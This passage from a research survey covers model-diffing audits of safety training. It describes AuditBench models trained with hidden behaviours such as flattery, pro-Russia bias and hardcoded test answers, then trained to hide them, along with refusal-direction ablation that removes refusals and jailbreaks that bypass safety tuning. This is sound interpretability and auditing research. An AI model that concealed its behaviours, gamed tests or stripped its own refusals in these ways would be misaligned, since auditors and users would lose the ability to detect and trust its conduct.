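Sheshadri and colleagues built the 56 AuditBench models to make such tests repeatable across many faults. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some models on 40,000 synthetic documents describing it and others on 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated it.

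Sheshadri and colleagues then used two methods to train the models not to confess. One had the model imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the other, called KTO, also penalised confessions. Before this training, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on transcripts confessed on about 9%. The researchers report that KTO cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

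The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. This rule is generous because an agent that always listed common faults, such as flattery and excessive agreement, would sometimes succeed without any evidence.

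With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%. All three had a helper model write many varied prompts and returned the target's answers, without looking at its activations. Five tools did use the model's internals: a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target:

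| Behaviour planted with | Concealment trained with | Change in success from internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | Imitation | Under 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

Part of this weak showing comes from one tool, which steers the target towards honesty. It cut the agent's overall success to 22.3%, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. On the models trained with transcripts and KTO, no tool, including those using helper models, beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

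The sparse autoencoder was of little use overall but helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, which returned features related to AI governance. With each of two helper-model tools, the agent discovered it in 15 of 16. Another model faked solutions to impossible coding problems by hardcoding the expected answers. The autoencoder returned features for programming-contest formats, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that a tool found nothing, since a better agent might have followed up on those features.

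These results can't be used to rank diffing methods, because none of the tools compared the target with the original Llama. The autoencoder tool selected the 50 strongest features at each token in the target alone. Many of them were probably just as strong in the original model, and subtracting the original's feature strengths on the same prompts would have removed them. But the AuditBench results for the largest components of the weight differences showed that diffing is also sensitive to how a behaviour was planted.

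### What the planted training also changes

Researchers know which behaviour they planted in a model, but not everything else the training changed. After building the first AuditBench models, Sheshadri and colleagues scanned about 11,000 of the agent's transcripts and found that in 20% of them the target had written the user's next message. Nearly all of these targets had been trained with KTO. The cause was a bug that made a user's message the desired answer in 11% of the KTO training pairs. If a diffing method had reported this behaviour, the benchmark would have marked its correct answer as wrong.

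Sheshadri and colleagues fixed the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. As a spot check, they compared three of the corrected models with the original Llama, using one diffing method based on outputs and one based on activations. The bug was gone, but the models sometimes made up facts, such as the fictional assistant's parameter count, or went off topic.

The training method can also make a planted behaviour easier or harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues built 61 small OLMo and Gemma models with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in discussions of the military. They planted each quirk with seven training methods and tuned the training so that the versions showed it about equally often, mostly within six percentage points. A stronger behaviour therefore couldn't explain why a diffing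 method found the quirk in one version and missed it in another.

Szablewski and colleagues tested activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and a variant of it called the Jacobian lens, applying each to the differences between a model and its parent. How easily quirks could be detected still varied widely with how they were trained, though no training method consistently made them easiest to detect. Quirks were often harder to find when their data was part of OLMo's original preference training rather than a separate later stage, and generally much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. The main results leave out sparse autoencoders because they gave so little valid signal.

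Unwanted traits in a real chat model are more likely to come from data mixed into its post-training than from a separate stage devoted to them. High scores on the usual model organisms therefore probably overstate how well diffing methods would work on real chat models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* had already suggested this after its agent did so well. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also calls it unclear whether a tool's gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

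Poor training can also hide a behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) retrained 80 model organisms from an earlier study, using a preference method that did less damage to their general abilities. The logit lens improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most. A diffing method can therefore fail on a model organism because the model's general abilities are damaged, and that failure would not show how well the method works on a good chat model.

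### A baseline that reads only outputs

Recording activations takes more access and more work than reading answers, so it should reveal something the answers don't. To test how much the answers alone reveal, Kempf and colleagues gave pairs of models 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and used the answers to form hypotheses such as "model A gives shorter answers".

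Two methods compared the models' answers. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between each pair of answers, a clustering program grouped similar differences, and Gemini summarised each group. In the second, Llama 3.3 70B processed all the answers, and a sparse autoencoder on its activations showed which features fired more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

A judge model then checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge rated the behaviour as stronger in one of the two answers. Its accuracy is the share of those prompts on which that answer came from the predicted model, so guessing would give 50%. Kempf and colleagues keep the two measures separate because a combined score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), can be the same for a rare but reliable difference and a common but unreliable one.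 For example, a hypothesis with 10% frequency and 100% accuracy scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, the same as one with 100% frequency and 55% accuracy (1 × 0.1 = 0.1).

One test used a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice. The first method's hypothesis about it was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). Only the first method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. Its hypothesis about shorter answers had a frequency of 83%, so an auditor who sorted the hypotheses by frequency would have read it long before the one about harmful advice.

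Neither method found the planted behaviour in a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Both reported shorter and sometimes repetitive answers, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. The assumption did appear when Kempf and colleagues asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were likely to bring it out. They sampled 200 answers to each of these 57 prompts from both the original and the fine-tuned model. Each model assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. A further test with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The behaviour was barely present in the answers, so no method that reads only answers could have found it there. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, but they didn't test this.

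They also compared two versions of a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and found changes that Google had not documented. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in a later preview, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. On this ordinary update, hypotheses averaged 63% accuracy for the first method and 72% for the second, compared with over 87% on the two model organisms, whose changes had been planted.

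The two methods did about equally well, but the first described the differences in more general terms. It reported that the preview used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Neither method used the internals of the models being compared, because the autoencoder worked on Llama's activations as Llama read the answers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reading outputs is as good as using a crosscoder. To rank crosscoders against these baselines, researchers would have to run them all on the same model organisms, ideally including the Gemma model that neither baseline could solve.

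### Diagnosing a silent refusal feature

Even a method that does well in such tests can mislead an auditor about a particular case. Suppose an auditor trains a crosscoder on a base model and its chat version and finds a chat-only feature that fires on harmful requests just before the chat model refuses. The chat model then complies with a new harmful request, and the feature stays at zero. The auditor might conclude that safety training never covered this kind of request and recommend adding examples of it. But at least three other explanations fit this observation, and adding examples might not fix the problem.

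Prompt format is the cheapest to check. Many chat-only features in Gemma fire mainly on the chat template's tokens, so the feature could be silent simply because the request reached the model without the template. The auditor can run the new request and one that the model normally refuses, each with and without the template. Suppose the feature's strengths are

| | With template | Without template |
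|---|---|---|
| Request the model normally refuses | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| New request | 3.7 | 0 |

In this case, the format explains the silence. If the new request had scored 0.1 with the template, the auditor would need another explanation.

The feature may also be wrongly labeled chat-only. If the base model already has the feature, it doesn't show what safety training added, and if it doesn't activate on a request, that is weak evidence that safety training fell short there. The auditor can check the label by using Latent Scaling on a set of refused requests.

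Steering the base model with a feature tests whether the model can respond to that feature, not whether it normally uses it. Kassem and colleagues steered original models with features that Delta-Crosscoder had picked out as specific to the fine-tuned models. One of the original models then endorsed a planted falsehood, that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. A model's later layers can respond to a direction even if its own activations seldom point that way. Barez and colleagues similarly note that a feature's apparent absence from the original model doesn't show that the model lacks representations that could produce the behaviour.

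The dictionary may also lack the relevant feature, because the chat model may represent the danger in this request through a concept the crosscoder never learned. That concept should then be in the reconstruction error. To look for it, the auditor can subtract the average activation on answered requests from the average on refused ones and scale the result to length 1. Suppose the activation on the new request measures 3.0 along this direction, and the crosscoder's reconstruction measures 0.2. The other 2.8 is in the error, so the crosscoder has missed most of the signal. The model would then have represented something about the request that usually leads to refusal and complied anyway, which is a different fault from not representing it.

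The auditor can test for a gap in safety training directly, instead of accepting that explanation only because the alternatives have failed. If there is a gap, the model should also comply, in the correct format, with rewordings of the request and with other requests on the same topic. Its activations should be low along the refusal direction in both the reconstruction and the error. A helpful-only version should behave like the final model on this topic but not on topics that safety training covered. Developers can also search the safety data for similar requests, which outsiders usually can't do.

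The feature may also play no part in refusing. Barez and colleagues note that finding a feature associated with a behaviour in a fine-tuned model doesn't show that the model uses the feature to produce it. If adding the feature's direction makes the model refuse the new request, the feature can at least cause a refusal. The explanations can also overlap. For example, a missing template could keep the feature from activating on a topic that safety training had covered only thinly.

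### Controls for a diff

An auditor can guard against many of these mistakes before a puzzling case turns up, with five controls:

- Train the dictionary again from a different random seed and check which features return. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, some of the narrower features did not return in every dictionary. A feature that appears only once may still be real, but the auditor shouldn't rest a diagnosis on its silence.

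- Fine-tune a copy of the earlier model on harmless data, with the same format and amount of training, and run the same diff on it. Differences that also appear there are not specific to the behaviour under study. This would have flagged any shortening or repetition in the Gemma model that came from fine-tuning in general. For a base model, the harmless data could be ordinary dialogues, and any refusal feature that appeared would not have come from safety examples. The stage-wise control on a model without the sleeper behaviour showed why this matters, since it produced plenty of suspicious features.

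- Use the same prompt format for both models and for harmful and harmless requests alike. If the chat template breaks the base model, the auditor can repeat the comparison with plain labels for the speakers and keep the differences that appear in both formats.

- Train the dictionary on more than one mixture of text, including one with many harmful requests and refusals. A dictionary that has seen few refusals may have no feature for them, whatever the model represents.

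- Steer with random directions of the same length as the feature's. If the feature is nothing special, it has a 1 in 20 chance of having a larger effect than all of 19 random directions. Purely random vectors are an easy comparison, because in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions their cosine similarity with any given direction is typically only about 0.02. Randomly chosen dictionary features make a harder test, since the model is more likely to respond to them.

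## What comparisons show about refusal

Refusing harmful requests is the most visible effect of safety training. Comparisons give mixed evidence on whether chat training creates refusal from nothing. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B found refusal features that look new, but several base models also refuse, and some of them respond to a refusal direction taken from their chat versions.

### Refusal features in Gemma 2 2B

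Minder and colleagues describe five refusal features among the crosscoder's 134 chat-only features. For each one, they read texts that activated it at different strengths, guessed what it stood for and tested the guess on short prompts they had written.

One feature responds to requests for harmful instructions. Its activation strength was 75.8 on "How to build a bomb?" but zero on "Why are men so evil?", "I really don't like french people" and "Should sex hurt?" Another feature responds to stereotypes. It scored zero on the bomb question, 53.5 on the question about men and 47.9 on the remark about the French. A summary table in the paper labels this second feature "requests for harmful instructions", which must be wrong because it scored zero on the bomb question. A third feature, for sensitive content in general, scored between 42 and 65 on all four prompts. A fourth, for harmful content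 in the user's message, ranged from 0 to 77.

The fifth feature fires after a refusal. Its activation reached 44.8 after Gemma declined to say something offensive about Swiss people, and 29.1 after a refusal to say where Paris is. The Paris question is harmless, so the feature must be tracking the refusal rather than any harm in the request. It also can't have caused the refusals it responds to, since those words were already written when it fired.

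Other chat-only features concern honesty and the model's persona. One detects false claims by the user. According to Dumas and colleagues, its activation reached 48.0 on the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and was zero on the claim that it is in Paris. Another responds to personal questions, with an activation of 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?" There are also features for two reasons to decline that are unrelated to harm: the request leaves out necessary information, or it needs information the model can't access.

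All five refusal features pass the Latent Scaling check. Their error ratios are close to zero and their reconstruction ratios between 0.06 and 0.25, so the sparsity penalty did not create them.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues steered the Gemma chat model with two of them while it read the question "How do I make cheese?" With the harmful-instructions feature, the model replied that it "cannot provide instructions for making cheese at home", because this takes specific knowledge, equipment and safety precautions. With the stereotype feature, it warned that stereotypes about the topic are harmful and that people should not be reduced to them. Both times, it still went on to discuss making cheese.

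The reasons Gemma gave match what the two features respond to, which suggests that each feature carries specific content and not just a general signal to refuse. The result for harmful instructions is more convincing because it needed only the highest strength the feature had reached on real text. The stereotype feature needed five times its highest strength, which pushes the activations far outside their normal range, and it produced more of a misplaced lecture than a refusal. One question about cheese is also very little evidence for how the features work on real harmful requests.

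### Template tokens

About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on template tokens. Among the refusal features, template tokens account for 27% of activations for the harmful-instructions feature, 32% for the stereotype feature and 97% for the feature that fires after a refusal.

The markers after the user's message are a convenient place to determine how to answer, because they are the first tokens at which the model has processed both the whole request and the cue that its turn is next.

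To test how much template tokens matter, Minder and colleagues used a variant of their KL patching test. They gave the chat model's later layers the chat activations on template tokens and the base activations everywhere else. Compared with using base activations throughout, this reduced the divergence by 52%, to 0.507, over the first nine tokens they measured, and by 15%, to 0.239, over whole answers. The more chat-specific half of the crosscoder's top-ranked features gave similar reductions of 50% and 18%.

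The two results are not fully comparable, however, because replacing a template token's activation brings in everything the chat model computed there, including whatever the crosscoder failed to learn. The test shows that much of the change occurs at these tokens, but not that the chat-only features make up most of it.

Those conversations were ordinary, so the test also provides little evidence about refusal in particular. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured refusal directly in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They gave three chat models harmful requests with and without the template tokens that normally follow the user's message.

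| Chat model | Refusals with the closing tokens | Refusals without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 59% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 98% | 81% |

Zhao and colleagues see this as support for a hypothesis by Leong and colleagues (2025) that safety training ties refusal too closely to the template. But even without the closing tokens, the models still refused most of the requests, so the tokens strengthen refusal but aren't necessary for it.

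### The first few words of an answer

Chat training has its largest effect at the start of an answer, where the base and chat models' predictions diverged more than three times as much as they did over whole answers. Minder and colleagues say this confirms what Qi and colleagues (2024) argued, that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

Part of the reason is that the opening influences everything after it. By the fortieth token, both models are continuing an answer that the chat model began, so the base model can follow the same style. After "I cannot help with that", even a base model is likely to continue with an explanation or apology. Chat training could therefore change a whole answer by changing its first few words. But the opening doesn't fully determine the rest of the answer, since Gemma explained how to make cheese after first refusing to.

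The threefold difference comes from conversations based on ordinary instructions. It supports Qi and colleagues' argument as applied to chat training as a whole, but showing that the argument also holds for safety training would require a comparison on harmful requests.

### Refusal in base models

If chat training mostly changes the opening of a response, base models may already be able to refuse. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both base and chat models refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models could already distinguish harmful from harmless requests to some extent.

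The prompts presented each request as a message from a user to an assistant, so a refusal was a plausible next line. One commenter on the post said a base model would probably predict less scrupulous replies from a "henchman" than from an assistant. The base models predict how an assistant would respond rather than follow a fixed policy of refusing.

The counts also include some answers that are not refusals on principle, because Kissane and colleagues counted any answer that began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" as a refusal. A model that says it can't help because it doesn't understand the request would count as refusing.

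### The refusal direction

Much of the work on refusal in base models builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They computed each chat model's refusal direction, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Suppressing this direction cut the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B on harmful requests from 95% to 1%. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, such as one to explain a machine learning algorithm in a single sentence.

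Suppressing the refusal direction reduced the general abilities of 13 chat models by less than 1% on average, but all of them did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, Llama 3 8B normally disputed the premise, but with the direction suppressed it suggested reasons for the cover-up. The refusal direction may therefore also help a model contradict its user, though Gemma 2 2B seems to have a separate feature for this.

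Arditi and colleagues then checked whether four base models already had the refusal directions found in their chat versions. The base models' activations lined up with the direction on harmful requests and much less on harmless ones, as in the chat models. They concluded that safety training repurposes a direction the base model already has. But this test can't show that base models use the direction to refuse, because a base model that only recognised dangerous topics, such as bombs, could produce the same result. Arditi and colleagues themselves believed that base models do not refuse harmful requests.

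Kissane and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma and Qwen using a refusal direction. Adding the direction made both models refuse over 88% of harmful requests, but it also made them refuse harmless ones. Suppressing it almost eliminated their refusals. Steering worked whether the direction came from the base model or the chat model. In these two families, chat training therefore seems to have strengthened a mechanism that already existed.

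Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested the reverse transfer, from base to chat model, and it mostly failed. Base Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of harmful requests, enough to compute a refusal direction. They applied this direction to the finished chat model and compared it with the chat model's own direction and with one from an intermediate model that had only been instruction-tuned.

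| Source of the direction | Harmless requests refused after adding it | Harmful requests refused after suppressing it |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 98% |
| Chat model | 100% | 1% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 98% | 36% |
| Base model | 8% | 95% |

The base direction also had very low cosine similarity with the other two. Du and colleagues also found limited transfer in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, where Kissane and colleagues had found that the chat direction works in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. By contrast, a direction for whether a statement is true was very similar in the base and chat versions of Llama, and the base version steered the chat model about as well as the chat model's own. The method can therefore detect a direction that survives post-training.

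However, the base model's refusal direction may simply be a poor estimate. Suppressing it in the base model only reduced refusals from 21% to 17%, so there was little reason to expect it to stop refusals in another model. Adding the direction to the instruction-tuned model did have an effect, making it refuse 85% of harmless requests.

A refusal direction is also hard to measure in a base model that refuses few requests. Suppose that, in both the base and chat models, harmful content adds 1 unit to an activation along one axis and refusing adds 2 units along another. The base model refuses 21% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, so the average difference between its activations on the two sets is (1, 0.4), which is mostly harmfulness. The chat model's refusal rates differ by 98 percentage points, so its average difference is (1, 1.96), which is mostly refusal. The cosine similarity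 between these two differences is only 0.75, even though the models represent both concepts identically.

That effect can't explain the whole result. With these refusal rates, it could not push the similarity much below 0.75, however large the refusal part was, and Du and colleagues found a very low similarity. They also picked the most effective layer and token position separately for each model, which could make the directions less comparable, but some of the difference is probably real.

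### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Harmfulness and refusal are separate in the toy example, and Zhao and colleagues found evidence that they are separate in chat models too. They recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last template token before the answer. They were most interested in cases where a model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

At the end of the request, the models' activations on accepted harmful requests mostly resembled those on refused harmful requests. At the last token of the chat template, they resembled those on accepted harmless requests. Harmless requests that the models wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. The models seemed to represent first whether a request was harmful and then, a few tokens later, whether they would refuse it.

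Zhao and colleagues then computed one direction at each position and steered with both. They took harmless requests, such as one about how to kill the lights in a room, and after each one asked whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, which is good evidence that this direction represents harm. Steering along the refusal direction left the answer at no. This is weaker evidence that the refusal direction represents something other than harm, because a direction that makes a model decline might favour "no" however harmful the model judged the request to be.

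The two can also change separately. Fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful requests had little effect on how they represented harmfulness.

This offers another explanation for what Arditi and colleagues saw in base models. They measured activations at a line break directly after the request, without any closing template tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that activations near that position represent harmfulness rather than refusal, so the base models may have represented harm without having any tendency to refuse. But Zhao and colleagues tested only chat models, so their results don't show when in training the two representations separate.

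Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts refusals into 11 categories and finds a distinct direction for each. The directions for safety and content policy are more similar to each other than to those for vague requests or requests beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering with different directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Based on sparse autoencoders, the study explains this by proposing that refusals share a core set of features, while other features belong to one category and shape the style of the refusal.

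Suppose two categories have the directions (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.64, so they differ. But steering with either one adds 0.8 along the first axis, and if that axis alone controls whether the model refuses, both have the same effect on the refusal rate. The 0.6 components, which lie along different axes, could still determine what reason the model gives.

Gemma's cheese answers fit this picture, since each feature produced a different reason for objecting. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly splits the directions for these two types of refusal into a shared part and a part specific to each type. A single direction can therefore turn most refusals on or off without containing everything a model represents about refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that suppressing individual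 directions left other refusal components in place.

### New features or old ones with new triggers

The crosscoder results and the work on base models support different accounts of safety training. The first is that training creates new refusal features. The strongest evidence for this is that Gemma's refusal features are nearly absent from the base model's activations and that transfer from the base model to the chat model failed in Llama 3.1 8B. The second is that the base model already has the necessary features, and training makes them fire in new situations. The evidence for this is that base models can refuse and that steering worked on base Gemma and base Qwen.

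The crosscoder evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one with new triggers. Latent Scaling doesn't resolve this ambiguity, since it only examines tokens on which the chat feature fires. One could check directly by running the base model on stories in which somebody refuses to do a dangerous favour, and measuring its activations along the chat feature's direction.

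The chat template may also make the features look newer than they are. Kissane and colleagues found that base Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense when they used Gemma's own template, but worked with a slightly altered one. If the 2B base model has the same problem, its activations on the template tokens will differ from the chat model's, even if it can represent the same features elsewhere. Some features may therefore count as chat-only just because the base model can't process the template properly.

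Evidence from base models is hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that newer base models may have seen chatbot conversations, including refusals, during pretraining. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 were both released after ChatGPT. Base Gemma evidently learned something about ChatGPT, since the partly converted Gemma in Dumas and colleagues' experiment named OpenAI as its maker. Commenters on Kissane and colleagues' post also pointed out that Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that Qwen 2's data included instructions and text written by earlier Qwen models. The data for Qwen 1.5 are less well documented, but its base version handled the chat template easily.

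Older models give a cleaner comparison because their training text predates ChatGPT. LLaMA 1 7B, one such model, still refused about half of the harmful requests, so some refusal develops without ChatGPT's transcripts. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Steering with the base model's own refusal direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call incompetent refusals, in which the model says it doesn't understand or can't help. Suppressing the refusal direction did not stop the base model from refusing.

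In a further test described in the post's discussion, Pythia 12B, another model trained on older text, refused 13% of harmful requests. With an introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were also incompetent. One explanation offered there is that people online very often write that they are sorry but can't help because they don't know how.

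For Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, the second account fits better. Their base models already treat harmful requests differently and can refuse them when the prompt casts the model as an assistant. Chat training makes this behavior much more reliable. For LLaMA 1, training seems to have changed the mechanism more. But LLaMA 1 and Pythia are less capable than newer models, and this could explain their clumsy refusals just as well as the lack of chatbot transcripts in their pretraining data. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to pretrain two copies of the same model, one with chatbot conversations in its data and one without, and then give both the same chat training.

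## Whether harmful capabilities were removed or suppressed

A refusal doesn't show whether safety training removed harmful knowledge or only suppressed it. The difference matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can train them further. It also matters for models on a company's own servers, because a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safety training) can only bring out knowledge the model still has.

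### Relearning as the measure

To tell removal from suppression, researchers can measure how much training brings the capability back and compare this with the training it takes to learn the capability for the first time:

r = N_relearn / N_fresh.

N_relearn is the number of training steps the safety-trained model needs to reach a given score, and N_fresh is the number needed by a control model that never had the capability. The ratio r is N_relearn divided by N_fresh. If the safety-trained model needs 50 steps and the control needs 2,000, r is 0.025 and safety training had only suppressed the capability. If the safety-trained model needs 1,900 steps, r is 0.95 and there was hardly anything left to recover. Removal is a matter of degree because r can fall between these values.

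The result of a retraining test depends heavily on the control. A network with random weights would have to learn English before it could learn chemistry, so almost any capability in the safety-trained model would look suppressed by comparison. A good control has the same general knowledge as the safety-trained model and lacks only the capability in question. Both models also need the same retraining data, since a model can do well on a test because the data contained the answers.

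Comparing base and chat models provides other evidence, which is less direct:

| Evidence | If training removed the capability | If training suppressed it | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Large changes where the model stored the capability | Small changes that block or redirect it | Small changes can have large effects, and researchers seldom know where a capability is |
| Features | Base-only features for the capability | Shared features for it, perhaps with new features for refusing | The dictionary may mislabel features or lack the relevant ones |
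| Relearning | About as slow as learning it afresh | Much faster | A suitable control may not exist |

Features are especially hard to interpret when asking whether a capability was removed or suppressed. A shared feature shows that both models represent a concept, but the chat model may no longer use it. For example, a chat model could recognise the name of a nerve agent after losing every fact about how to make it. A feature found only in the base model may be an artifact of the sparsity penalty or of a small dictionary.

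The dictionary may also miss knowledge that the model still has. A model stores facts in its weights, and they appear in its activations only when they are relevant to the text. If a chat model starts refusing before it retrieves a recipe, its activations on that request won't contain the recipe, and neither will a dictionary trained on them.

### New features and old features in new places

Crosscoders cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different text, because both can appear as chat-only features. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation and leave it as an open problem.

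One check is to compare a chat-only feature's direction with the directions of the shared features. Lindsey and colleagues mention that Yun and colleagues used a similar rule within one model, treating a feature as the same across layers if it had the same direction. A close match would suggest that the feature represents an old concept in a new place. A missing match would be weaker evidence that the concept is new, because training might have rotated an old concept's direction.

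The same ambiguity affects base-only features, which matter more for the question of removal. A base-only feature could represent a concept that the chat model has lost or one that it still uses elsewhere. Minder and colleagues focused on chat-only features and left base-only and shared ones largely unexplored. Crosscoders tend to miss features that belong to one model, so finding only five base-only features with their BatchTopK crosscoder doesn't show that chat training removed almost nothing.

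### A wrapper around an old ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) provide some of the best-known evidence that fine-tuning hides abilities without removing them. They worked with small transformers whose abilities they could control, either by compiling a program into the weights or by training on text from an artificial grammar. They count a model as having a capability if a linear map can recover the right answer from its activations at some layer, regardless of what the model outputs.

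In the main experiment, a model learned to count how often certain letters appear in a string, mostly the letter a, and was then fine-tuned to count b instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could either learn to count b or keep counting a and add one. Both methods give the correct answer, 5, for a string with four a's and five b's. For a string with four a's and two b's, counting a and adding one still gives 5, but the correct answer is 2.

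Models that had rarely counted b in pretraining did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper around the old ability. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons made the model count a again and get worse at counting b. A linear map could still recover the number of a's from the model's activations. A learning rate ten times higher damaged the old ability more, so how much survives depends on how aggressively the developer fine-tunes.

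The researchers then retrained the models to count a. The control, a model pretrained to count b, reached full accuracy only at the higher learning rate, after 4,500 steps. Models that had often counted b in pretraining performed well again after 100 to 1,000 steps, but those that had used the shortcut took about 3,000. Jain and colleagues say the capability revives in only a few gradient steps. However, the shortcut models needed about two thirds as many steps as the control (r ≈ 2/3), which is closer to removal than to suppression.

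Their test on stories resembles safety training more closely. They pretrained models on short, simple stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, using three methods at two learning rates each. Next, they trained these six models, and a control whose pretraining stories had no twists, to write twists. After 30 steps, the six models put twists in 44% to 88% of their stories, compared with 31% for the control. After 3,000 steps, the control had caught up, at 81%.

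Part of this lead existed because the fine-tuning hadn't worked very well. Four of the six models were still writing twists in 31% to 69% of their stories when the retraining began. The other two started at 12%, the same as the control, and reached 44% and 56% after 30 steps. Nearly all of the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 16 stories. If so, those two models led the control by two and four stories after 30 steps.

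The training loss is stronger evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models and never got as low in the control. Even so, writing a plot twist is much simpler than a harmful capability such as planning a cyberattack.

### A change aimed at unsafe inputs

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built an artificial version of safety training. Each input combined a task with an object, as in "design a cycle" or "design a bomb". Whether a request is safe depends on the combination, since designing a cycle is harmless and so is asking for the history of bombs. The models first learned to perform all the tasks. Safety training then taught them to answer unsafe combinations with a null token, the equivalent of a stock refusal.

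The researchers tried three training methods. The first used only examples of the preferred answer. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trained on pairs of answers and made the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The third, unlearning, also lowered the probability of the unsafe answer.

This design provides an instruction-tuned model and the same model with only safety training added, a pair that comparisons of released models usually lack. Jain and colleagues subtracted one model's weights from the other's and studied the difference, ΔW, mainly in the feed-forward blocks of the last two layers. ΔW strongly affected activations on unsafe inputs and had almost no effect on safe ones. Its outputs also lay mostly in directions that the original matrix could not produce.

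A toy matrix shows what this means:

W = [1, 0; 0, 0]
ΔW = [0, 0; 0, 0.5]

For a safe input (1, 0), the output is (1, 0) before and after safety training. For an unsafe input (0.6, 0.8), safety training changes the output from (0.6, 0) to (0.6, 0.4). The nonzero second number marks the input as unsafe, and later layers can use it to produce a refusal. The first number stays the same, so this matrix still computes everything it did before.

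Jailbreaks showed that the models could still perform unsafe tasks. Against one version trained with DPO, they succeeded 31.5% to 97.2% of the time, depending on the type. When they succeeded, the activations resembled those on safe inputs, and ΔW had little effect. The attacks needed no retraining, which is strong evidence that the capabilities were suppressed rather than removed.

The evidence from real models is less specific. Jain and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with their chat versions and found that safe and unsafe requests also formed separate clusters, especially in deeper layers. But the chat versions differ from the base models by all of post-training, not just safety training. Separate clusters also show only that a model distinguishes the requests, not that it can still carry out the harmful ones. Ponkshe and colleagues found no distinct safety subspace in released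 models, which is another reason to doubt that the change is always so specific to unsafe inputs.

### Toxic neurons after preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a real language model, though a small and old one. They used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic and looked at what happened to the neurons that produce toxic language. A feed-forward block adds

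m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x),

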